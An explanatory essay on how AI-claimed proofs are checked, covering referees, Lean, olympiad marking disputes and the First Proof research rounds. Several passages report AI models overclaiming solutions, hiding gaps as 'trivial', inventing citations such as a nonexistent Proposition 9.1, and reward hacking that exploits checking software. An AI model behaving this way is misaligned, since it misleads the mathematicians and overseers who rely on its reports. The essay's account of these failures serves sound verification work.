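# Checking Mathematical Results Claimed by AI: Human Referees and Proof Assistants

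## What has to be checked when an AI claims a theorem

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved, and a proof is an argument that shows the statement must be true. AI systems now write proofs of research-level theorems, including some that answer famous questions, faster than mathematicians can read them. To decide whether to believe such a proof, mathematicians can read it, search older papers for the same result, or translate the argument into a language that lets a computer check every step. Each method settles some questions about a claim but not others, as an example from 2026 shows.

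OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May of that year that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully rescaled grid gives more, n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in that exponent shrinks to zero very slowly as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must shrink in the same way in every arrangement. The model's proof constructs, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Any such δ disproves the conjecture, however small. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives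 a simplified proof for human readers, in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of those colleagues, has since raised it to 0.014.

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters and offered money for answers to many of them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these "Erdős problems" on a website, at first for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. AI companies later used the collection to test their models. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems on the site as of 17 October 2026, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were not. On the site, "open" means only that Bloom knows of no solution, and he warns that papers he has not seen may contain one.

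### Informal and formal proofs

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the exact definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom, from a set that everyone agrees on beforehand, or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A patient reader can check such a list without any insight.

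Hardly any mathematician writes out every step of a proof. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023), which draws on 95 interviews, nearly all with editors of mathematics journals, describes published proofs as arguments addressed to other experts. Mathematicians deliberately leave out routine steps because a complete version would be too long for anyone to take in. A proof in this ordinary prose is an informal proof. A formal proof is written in a computer language and is complete enough for a program to check each step down to the axioms. For example, an informal proof that two even numbers have an even sum writes the numbers as 2m and 2k and their sum as 2(m + k). A formal proof also needs a definition of "even", the rule that turns 2m + 2k into 2(m + k), and a justification of that rule. The missing pieces are trivial in this example, but in a research paper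 they can run to pages, and an error may be in a step the author described as "easy to see".

A proof assistant is software that checks formal proofs written by people or AI systems. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013; others include Coq, Isabelle and Mizar. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof, and a shared library called mathlib supplies definitions and theorems that people have already reviewed. Formal proofs can be much longer than ordinary ones. Alon and colleagues needed only a few pages for the unit distance proof, whereas *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a Lean version of 14,831 lines, even though that version assumes two older published theorems.

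Writing a proof formally can expose a gap that its author has repeatedly missed. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes such a gap in a sixty-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist and an outsider to mathematics, needed to prove that certain expressions never take a square value, but the manuscript showed only that they were not squares of polynomials. This is a weaker fact. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square. Lean did not identify the mistake, but it would accept the last step only if Fukui stated the stronger claim as a separate assumption. Once the claim was written separately, Fukui could see that the manuscript contained no proof of it.

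### What a referee does

Fukui had begun that work on the advice of a referee, an expert who reads a proof for a journal and judges whether it is correct, new and worth publishing. The referee had not looked for the error. Long proofs of famous problems by unknown authors nearly always contain an error, and few specialists will spend weeks finding it.

Even when a paper gets a full reading, referees do less than outsiders often imagine. Editors usually ask only one person to check a paper. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours of work, though some remembered papers that took fifty hours, and one spent about six weeks on little else. Instead of checking every line, referees work out the argument's structure, find the steps that need a new idea, and read those closely. They accept steps they could carry out themselves. Under official guidelines, a referee should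 be "reasonably convinced". The interviewees held the author chiefly responsible for correctness, and most accepted that some mistakes will always get through.

The journal process takes far longer than reading the paper. *Checking correctness* cites a typical gap of more than a year between a mathematics paper's appearance online and its publication, and *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) found delays of one to three years at a few mathematics journals. The American Mathematical Society tells its editors to write to an author and explain the delay if they have not reached a decision after twelve months. Much of this time is spent waiting, which *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) attributes to the search for referees, referees who put the job off, and successive rounds of revision.

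Two OpenAI researchers bypassed the review queue by asking Daniel Litt, who knew the number theory in the unit distance proof, to check it. He was soon convinced. Victor Wang, another of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, thinks it mattered a good deal that the simplified argument was short, because people might have been less willing to give time to the details of a longer one.

### Four questions

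A checker first has to establish that the result matches the problem. Erdős had asked for an upper bound and the model produced a counterexample, so Bloom went back to the wording of the prize. In 1995 Erdős had offered 500 dollars for either a proof or a disproof, so the model's result qualifies. Even a Fields Medalist can mistake what has been shown. Timothy Gowers misheard the news on a video call, believed that the model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening adjusting his view of the future of mathematics before an email corrected him. When the proof is formal, the kernel checks it against the theorem as someone typed it into Lean, and a person still has to judge whether the typed version expresses the problem.

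The next check is whether the proof is correct. A good referee can make an error unlikely, and a proof assistant can make one much less likely, provided that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem and the code assumes nothing beyond the accepted axioms.

Novelty has to be checked separately from correctness, because a correct proof may repeat an old one. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated solution to Erdős problem 333, believing it to be the first that an AI had found entirely alone. Within hours another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. The unit distance theorem was new, but Melanie Matchett Wood objected that OpenAI's paper failed to cite closely related ideas already in the literature. A literature search that finds no earlier proof makes it probable, but not certain,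 that a result is new.

The last thing to check is whether anyone understands the proof. Bloom's test for AI-generated work is whether it has taught mathematicians something about the problem, and for the unit distance proof he answers with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory bears on questions of this kind, but it brought no new geometric tools. By contrast, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved before anyone could explain the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Anthropic's model Claude, as seventeen million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Fukui records that within about a day other people had rebuilt it on their own machines and two Lean organisations had certified both the statement and the proof. But Alpöge had written in the note that he had not yet mastered the mathematics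 around the argument.

In the table, "human marker" covers anyone who reads and judges a written proof, whether a referee or an examiner.

| Question | Human marker | Literature search | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the result match the problem? | Yes, by comparing it with the original question | Helps, by finding the original wording | Only in part: a person must judge the formal statement |
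| Is the proof correct? | Usually, without a guarantee | No | Yes, for the formal statement and the listed axioms |
| Is the result new? | Partly, from memory | Yes if it finds an earlier proof; otherwise only probably | No |
| Does anyone understand it? | Yes, by explaining it and using its ideas | No | No |

Fukui's list of a referee's duties also includes deciding who deserves credit and whether a result matters. A proof assistant doesn't help with judging importance. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, notes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

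### Why the task has changed

The importance of a result determines who, if anyone, will read its proof, and readers were already scarce before AI began writing proofs. In the early 2000s, leading journals began asking senior mathematicians for a "quick opinion" on a paper's importance, sometimes based on only a few minutes' reading, and had the proofs checked only if the opinion was good. Editors quoted in Greiffenhagen's *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023) explained that the number of papers had grown enormously but the number of experts had not.

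AI has made that imbalance much worse. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes the summer of 2026, when proofs of decades-old conjectures seemed to arrive every week. On 8 September OpenAI announced the solution of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. In October the company released 722 manuscripts at once. A single referee spending eight to ten hours on each would need three or four working years to get through them. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that amateurs are also producing papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI both wrote and checked the proof, and which no human has read or will read.

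DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the October release industrial pollution. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using it. That process requires attention, which they think a flood of unexamined manuscripts uses up. Fukui agrees that acceptance is social but thinks the social part now comes before and after the checking, which a machine does. People have to agree on the formal statement before the proof arrives and make sense of the argument afterwards. This seems right for the Riemann hypothesis, since mathlib already contained a statement that experts had examined. Most results have no such statement, as Fukui concedes, and the complaint about attention still applies to them.

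### Honest mistakes and trained persuasion

Checking has always had to catch honest errors, and there are many of them. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes how he and his colleagues used the model GPT-6.1 Sol to look for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 papers posted online between January 2025 and July 2026. The model reported major errors, meaning ones that would require reworking a central claim, in about 6% of the papers. The share was 1.5% in 137 papers from August and September 2026, perhaps because authors had begun to run such checks before posting. The method finds false theorems but would miss a broken proof of a true one, so the share of papers with a serious flaw somewhere could well be higher.

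A second reason to check AI proofs is the way models are trained. Developers often reward a model when a person, another model or a program accepts its answer. This reinforces whatever gets accepted, which is usually a correct proof but can also be a confident paragraph that hides a missing step, or code that exploits a fault in the checking software. Researchers call these failures reward hacking, and they require no intention to deceive. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has done much to bring Lean to mathematicians, discusses the problem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He concludes that AI-generated code must pass certain tests before anyone relies on it, not that Lean checks are worthless. Wood expects that it will often be easier for an AI to convince people it has a proof than to find one, and she does not think mathematicians are ready for this.

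Greiffenhagen's referees described habits that suit honest colleagues. They trust authors with good records, look hard at whatever seems suspicious and skip the standard steps. This works tolerably well because human authors tend to make mistakes where the mathematics is difficult, and lose their reputation if they do so often. But a proof from a model that has learned to satisfy readers may have its weak step in the line that looks most routine. A theorem also deserves a harder look if its author wrote the formal statement. Fukui considered the Riemann hypothesis proof trustworthy partly because other people had fixed the statement years earlier.

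## Marking olympiad proofs by hand

A persuasive but faulty proof is easiest to catch when the reader already knows a correct one. Markers have this advantage at a mathematical olympiad, a contest in which school students write full proofs. The organisers fix the wording of each problem and already have a solution, and nobody expects a contestant's argument to be new to mathematics, so the marker only has to decide whether the proof is correct and complete.

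The best-known contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in 1959. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), whose top scorers can win places on the American IMO team, has the same format.

### Eleven models and four judges

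By early 2025 the leading models matched top human contestants on the AIME, a qualifying contest for the USAMO. But the AIME requires only numerical answers, and a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs. They began within hours of the 2025 USAMO problems' release, before solutions could enter training data. They told each model in the prompt that human judges would grade its answer and that it would lose marks for skipping important steps.

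Each of the eleven models tried all six problems four times, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. This produced 264 scripts. The team cut out the preliminary reasoning, removed the models' names and converted the solutions to PDF files, so that judges could not favour a model with a good reputation.

All four judges had either belonged to a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They first read written instructions and marked three problems from the 2024 USAMO as a trial, which revealed a few misunderstandings. Each judge then took three of the six problems, so two judges independently marked each script. This gave each judge 132 scripts, for 528 markings in total.

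The USAMO doesn't publish official solutions or marking schemes, so the team wrote its own schemes. It gathered solutions from sources such as the Art of Problem Solving forums, had the judges verify them, and divided the points among the main steps. When an attempt used an approach the scheme didn't cover, the judges decided how many points its progress earned. They recorded a reason whenever they gave partial credit. The published scores are averages over both judges and all four attempts.

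The procedure's one weakness was that the team added five models after the first round of marking, and the judges had some idea of where those models' scripts came from. The four highest scores all belong to models added late.

### One script, point by point

Problem 1 concerns the digits of nᵏ in base 2n, which works like base ten but with 2n in place of ten. For example, if n = 11 and k = 3, the number is 1331 and the base is 22. Since 1331 = 2 × 22² + 16 × 22 + 11, the digits are 2, 16 and 11. Contestants had to prove that, for any fixed k and d, every digit is greater than d when n is odd and large enough.

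In their appendix, Petrov and colleagues print the scheme for this problem and a judge's notes on a correct, human-written solution that earned all seven points. In the table, i is a digit's position, counting from 0 at the right; ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down; and "mod" means the remainder after division. The last column shows the working for the middle digit of the example.

| Step | Points | What the script must contain | Example: n = 11, k = 3, i = 1 |
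|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for each digit | 1 | The digit is ⌊nᵏ/(2n)ⁱ⌋ mod 2n | 1331/22 rounds down to 60, and 60 mod 22 = 16 |
| Changing the order | 3 | Take the remainder first, then divide and round down | 1331 mod 22² = 363, and 363/22 rounds down to 16 |
| Lower bound | 2 | The digit is at least ⌊n/2ⁱ⌋ | 363 is a multiple of 121, and 121/22 rounds down to 5 |
| Finish | 1 | A large enough bound on n, and a proof that nᵏ has at most k digits | 1331 is less than 22³, so it has at most three digits |

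Almost half the points go to the change of order because the rest of the proof depends on it. Taking the remainder first means dividing nᵏ by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹. Both numbers are multiples of nⁱ⁺¹, so the remainder is also a multiple of nⁱ⁺¹. It cannot be zero, because nᵏ is odd and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ is even. The remainder is therefore at least nⁱ⁺¹, and dividing that by (2n)ⁱ gives n/2ⁱ, the lower bound in the third row.

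The last point is easy to lose. The bound n/2ⁱ halves with every step to the left, so it would be useless if the number of digits grew with n. But there are at most k digits, because nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ. Each digit is therefore at least ⌊n/2ᵏ⁻¹⌋, and any n above 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1) is large enough. Under the scheme, an otherwise perfect script that omits the one-line bound on the number of digits gets six points.

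### What the judges found

A version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May 2025 had the highest average, 12.6 points out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2.0 or less, which is under 5% of the points. Some rows in the table differ from their totals by 0.1 because of rounding. The last row gives the highest score in each column.

| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Other four problems (of 28) | Total (of 42) |
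|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Best of the other seven | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Nearly all the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the easiest. Of the 168 scripts from the seven weaker models, only one, an attempt by Grok 3 at Problem 1, earned full marks. A statistical test separated the top four models from most of the others but could not rank those four, which is unsurprising with only six problems.

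The home-made marking scheme and the incomplete anonymity barely weaken the main finding. On four of the six problems, almost every script was worth no marks, and a more generous scheme could hardly have changed that. The late entrants' scores were low even if the judges favoured them. Three of the top four models also came out after the problems were public, so their training data could have included solutions, which would also have helped them.

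The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so a marker learns almost nothing from the confidence of an AI script. The notable exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof. People who fail an olympiad problem, by contrast, have usually not found a solution and tend to know it.

For each failed script, the judges recorded the first wrong or badly explained step and put it into one of four classes. Faulty logic was the most common. Claude 3.7, for instance, showed something for one coefficient of a polynomial and then treated it as shown for all of them. Other scripts relied on an unproven assumption, as when o3-mini wrongly assumed that a certain point in the geometry problem lay outside a circle. The judges used the label "creativity" for approaches that could never have worked. For example, Problem 3 describes a game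 that Alice can always win, but most models tried to prove that Bob wins it.

The fourth class was miscalculation. Problem 5 is to find every k for which the kth powers of the numbers in row n of Pascal's triangle add up to a multiple of n + 1, for every n. The answer is all even k. The original DeepSeek-R1 ruled out k = 4 because of row 7, which is 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7, 1. It gave the sum of the fourth powers as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8. The true sum is 3,395,016, or 8 × 424,377. A marker could have spotted the error without recalculating the sum, because the row consists of four matching pairs, so the sum must be even.

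Some failures looked like effects of training. On the same problem, QwQ correctly found that k could be any even number, then gave its final answer as 2. Developers often reward models for a single boxed answer, and QwQ had reasoned that the problem needed one. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial", and a referee who skims routine lines would miss these gaps. All four of Gemini's attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the judges could not find. A human marker could catch all these errors, but only by reading every line of 132 scripts. Petrov and colleagues also had AI models grade the scripts, and most gave far too many points.

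### How the IMO marks its contestants

Double marking is an IMO custom, and the IMO's own version, which its *General Regulations* (2025) call coordination, is more elaborate. The leader and deputy leader of each national team read their own students' scripts, and coordinators provided by the host country read them independently. Both sides use a marking scheme that the Jury, made up of all the team leaders, approved before the exam. Two coordinators then meet the leaders to agree on a whole-number score for each script. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the person in charge of that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator, and finally to the Jury for a decision. Because the host supplies the coordinators, its own students' scripts go to the leaders of the country that proposed the problem.

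*Proof or Bluff?* averaged two judges' scores, whereas at the IMO one side argues for the student and the other, the coordinators, defends consistency across all the scripts. Evan Chen (2025) describes this process from the coordinators' perspective in *IMO 2024 and 2025*. The coordinators first try the problem themselves. They must finish the marking scheme before they see any student's work, so they have to guess which partial solutions will appear.

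In 2024 Chen's team could make good guesses about what students would write. Its problem was about a snail crossing a grid with hidden monsters, and the team fully described every optimal strategy. Even so, the first draft of the marking scheme took most of a day. Only two of its eleven or so items mattered for nearly all scripts, and most students scored 0, 1 or 7 points.

In 2025 the guesses were less successful. Chen's problem was to find how fast a certain kind of function can grow, and the coordinators spent a lot of time arguing about a deduction that he doesn't think any student made. The scheme also didn't cover some errors that students did make. One student gave a construction that failed only at a single value, and another got the final constant wrong through a small, fixable slip. The scheme was harsh too, and several times Chen called the head of the problem over to assure a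 leader that it really was that strict.

An outsider using their own marking scheme could easily give a flawed proof a different score from the official one. Any marker should give a proof with no gaps the full seven points, but markers can disagree about what counts as a gap.

### Who can certify a score

The problem became a public dispute at the 2025 IMO. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points, with full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. IMO coordinators had marked DeepMind's scripts, while OpenAI had recruited its own markers. In a statement quoted in Thaman's thread *gdm claims gold medal* (2025), the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's score and said that graders had found most of its solutions easy to follow.

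That year, 35 was also the lowest score that earned a gold medal. Losing one point on any of the five solutions would have meant silver instead, so the medal depended on how strictly they were marked.

Mathematicians had foreseen this difficulty. In June, in Jiang's thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), Joseph Myers pointed out that AI scores are comparable with human ones only if the markers use the same schemes, which the IMO does not publish. He wanted AI scripts to go to coordinators who had just marked students' work on the same problems. Myers also thought that the AI should choose which of its attempts to submit, rather than have people pick the best of a hundred. Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist and Lean advocate, agreed on both points and added that nobody knew which companies were taking part, so those that did badly could say nothing.

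After OpenAI's announcement, Myers doubted that any of the 91 coordinators had seen the company's scripts. Another participant in the thread thought the proofs were so hard to read that their score would depend on how charitable the grader was. Jiang had skimmed some of the proofs without checking them and thought the style was terse but clear.

In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Willison quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who says that about two months before the contest the IMO wrote to the company about a version in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, and Brown says nobody offered it an ordinary-language version. DeepMind's official marking shows that one existed, but not that OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI did publish its proofs, so anyone who could follow them could check them. Chen recommends checking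 the proofs instead of reading headlines, and he regards the comparison with human medals as a distraction.

DeepMind's certificate drew criticism too. The company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described the results as "officially graded and certified". A day later, a volunteer grader at the contest, writing in *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". The grader argued that asking a couple of coordinators for their opinion is very different from sending scripts through channels that all the officials have endorsed. At dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of one AI company had brought laptops over to graders and asked them to mark solutions on the spot.

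The president's statement carries more authority than a couple of private opinions, and it makes the 35 points hard to doubt. It does not show that DeepMind's scripts went through full coordination, in which leaders argue one side and there is a right of appeal. Dolinar had also said that the IMO could confirm that a proof was correct, but not how much computing power a company had used, whether a person had helped, or whether the result could be repeated.

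Those conditions affect any comparison with students. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that its model had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. DeepMind also kept to the time limit but gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints on olympiad problems. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objects in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that models often write many solutions and then choose the strongest. She compares this to letting several students work separately and hand in only the best script. Myers would allow multiple attempts as long as the AI chooses which one to submit. How a proof was selected does not affect whether it is correct, and a marker who sees only the submitted proof cannot tell how many attempts came before it.

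Outsiders could test only publicly available models. MathArena, the project behind *Proof or Bluff?*, did so with the 2025 IMO problems. According to Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*, the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, or about 13 points, and MathArena summed up the results as "Not Even Bronze". The project's later paper, *MathArena* (2025), covers newer models such as GPT-5 and still reports every score on that contest as below 40%. The gap between 13 points and the companies' 35 made people want the companies' results verified, but outsiders couldn't do this independently because the models were unreleased.

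A correct score can also be less informative than it seems. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems both companies solved were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any AI systems had solved. Only six of the 630 human contestants got full marks on the sixth problem.

### Full marks in 2026

AI scores have risen since then. On the 2026 USAMO, one research model scored 35 points, ten above the gold cutoff, when it used extra computation on each problem. At the IMO in Shanghai that July, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), reported perfect scores. According to The Standard, only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

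Xiaohongshu described conditions that address several of the complaints from 2025. It said that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a set time, and were forbidden any human help, and that the organisers graded the solutions. Xiaohongshu has an interest in promoting its score, but coordinators had asked for this procedure a year earlier. The result may also become easier to repeat. Richard Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu has promised to release its model, dots-note-3.0, for anyone to run, but he gives no release date.

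Official marking may soon matter less for the IMO, since perfect scores are no longer rare. The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other models, including systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported a perfect 42 points for each. His trial was private, and its scores don't have the standing of marks signed by a coordinator.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, another contest for students, has written rules for AI entrants. For 2026, the contest's existing international jury will judge the AI models, and each competing organisation may nominate one person to join the jury, subject to approval (IOAI, 2026). Developers therefore have a say in the marking, much as team leaders do at the IMO, but do not mark their own work.

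### What research proofs lack

An olympiad marker usually knows the answer before reading a script. If Alice wins the game in Problem 3, the marker knows that a proof of Bob's victory contains a mistake and only has to find it. Someone checking a research claim may not know whether the theorem is true. If they read the proof carefully and find no error, the proof may be correct, or they may have missed an error.

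Olympiad proofs are also short, because contestants must be able to solve the problems with school mathematics in a few hours. Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) are dated 17 July, the day after the second exam paper. The contest's first problem starts with 2026 whole numbers greater than 1 on a blackboard. A move replaces two numbers on the board, m and n, both greater than 1, with their greatest common divisor and with their least common multiple divided by that divisor. Contestants had to show that exactly one number greater than 1 is left at the end, and that it is the same whatever moves the player makes.

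The second part takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose a prime p appears a times in m and b times in n, with a no larger than b. After the move, it appears a times in one of the new numbers and b − a times in the other. The pairs (a, b) and (a, b − a) have the same greatest common divisor, so no move changes the greatest common divisor of all the exponents of p on the board. At the end, only one number still has any prime factors, so its exponent of p must equal that greatest common divisor. The starting numbers therefore determine the final one. A marker can hold this whole argument in mind at once, which nobody can do with a hundred-page research paper.

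Research also has no marking scheme that lists the necessary steps and says how many marks to deduct for a gap, so experts have to agree on their own standard. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes paid graders who met at Harvard for two days to judge AI answers to research-level problems, a job that typically takes half a year or more. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and looked easy to repair, which is roughly what journals mean by "accept with minor revisions". Several answers were close to that line, so the final scores were slightly uncertain.

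## Refereeing research-level proofs

In a narrow research field, only a few people may be able to follow a proof well enough to referee it. Their reports are usually confidential, so outsiders rarely see how they reach a verdict. First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians started in February 2026 to test AI systems on research problems, is an exception. Since its second round, it has published the problems, the AI solutions and the referees' reports.

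### A first round without referees

For the first round, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, set ten questions from their own research. They had a proof of each, roughly five pages or less, that they had never made public. They posted the questions on 5 February and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, explains that people were unlikely to solve the problems within the one-week limit without AI, since Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, had needed longer than that to solve her own with a coauthor.

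The organisers set no marking scheme. A question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples, so an expert has to read each solution instead of comparing it with the author's answer. Within four days, claimed solutions were flooding the organisers' email and social media. Williams said that a model will write something confident about 90% of the time, and many of the people sending solutions didn't know the fields well enough to judge them. Daniel Litt, who would later check the unit distance proof, looked over many of them and thought most were bogus. One problem also turned out not to be secret, because Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, had overlooked a partial proof on his own website and the Wayback Machine had kept a copy.

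Entrants ranged from individuals with a chatbot to AI companies. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, claimed to have solved two problems and described both solutions as "under audit". OpenAI claimed five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Experts had reviewed the model's output, and the company had asked the model to expand on some answers. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called the week a "chaotic sprint" and admitted the methodology left a lot to be desired. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, note that OpenAI at first considered one solution likely correct, then backed away from that view after criticism from experts and other participants.

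Nobody could say how much of the work the model did itself. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's statement that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and calls this a breach of the project's rules. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules.

The round therefore has no official scores. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt estimates that the models between them solved "maybe eight" of the ten and also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The models would overstate a published result they cited, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. According to Harvard FAS, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, so for the next round they recruited referees.

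### Choosing the referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which ran from March to June 2026 with ten new problems from other mathematicians. Each contributor supplied a proof of at most eight pages and a statement of what was new in the argument and how hard the problem was. One expert checked each proof. Contributors also tried their problems on public models. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because an AI search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

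This time the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system got one attempt at the ten problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Systems could use only models that anyone could buy access to, which ruled out the companies' internal models. OpenAI was the only company to enter. The other three entrants were academic teams with harnesses, which are programs that call existing models many times to draft and check an answer.

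The organisers asked each problem's authors to suggest referees. After several rounds of invitations they had three experts per problem, 30 in all, and they assigned two or three to each solution depending on how intricate it looked. They replaced the systems' names with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and received modest research funding. They could discuss the mathematics with one another but had to reach their own verdicts. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

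In a small field, the best-qualified referee may not be neutral. Richard Schwartz set Problem 2, a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years when he proved it. One of the problem's referees complained that a solution had cited other papers but not "mine", so Schwartz was evidently judging the answers too.

### Finding the step that carries the proof

The referees found that AI solutions often covered routine material in meticulous detail but gave little argument for the hardest step. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8, for example, was mostly lucid, but it had only a vague paragraph and some irrelevant citations where the main argument should have been. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who set that problem, had predicted where the difficulty would lie, giving an advanced AI system a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction but only a 40–50% chance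 of verifying that it worked. ProofCouncil, the harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, stated as known a property that its construction needed, but one of the works it cited proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant.

The weak step can also be a single phrase. Problem 5 asked whether a certain random process can have more than one invariant measure, a statistical equilibrium that the process leaves unchanged. ChatGPT's proof needed a property to hold from every starting point, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only from almost every starting point, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the difficult part of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. ProofCouncil solved the problem by a route the problem's authors had not used, and all three referees rated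 its solution essentially flawless. The authors' own proof had taken them four to five weeks.

Referees can often test a doubtful claim on a small case before they try to follow its proof. In Problem 3, each coin lands heads with probability p, and the coins' weights add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. With three coins of equal weight and p = 0.4, the heads weigh at least 0.4 only if two or more coins land heads. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the property fails. The same three coins rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2.

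Nobody has a complete answer to Problem 3. The mathematicians who set it could prove the property only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, although they suspect it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The solution passed, and the second family seems to be new. That family includes 2/7, which disproves a conjecture in the Princeton team's solution that only 0 and the fractions 1/k work.

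The UCLA team's harness and ChatGPT both tried to cover the whole range up to 1/3. Referees constructed a counterexample to a lemma in UCLA's solution. They distrusted ChatGPT's solution because a slightly weaker version of one of its lemmas would already imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. The lemma therefore needed a careful proof, but the sources ChatGPT cited for it did not contain one.

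Rescaling is another quick test. Problem 4 compares the side lengths of two four-dimensional boxes, and the Princeton solution stated two inequalities about them on its first page. A referee multiplied all the side lengths by c. The left-hand sides of the inequalities scaled by c⁴ and the right-hand sides by c⁵, so neither inequality could hold for boxes of every size.

ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 quoted a theorem that was practically the same as the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees recognized that the theorem was invented, but someone outside the field would have had to find and read the paper to know.

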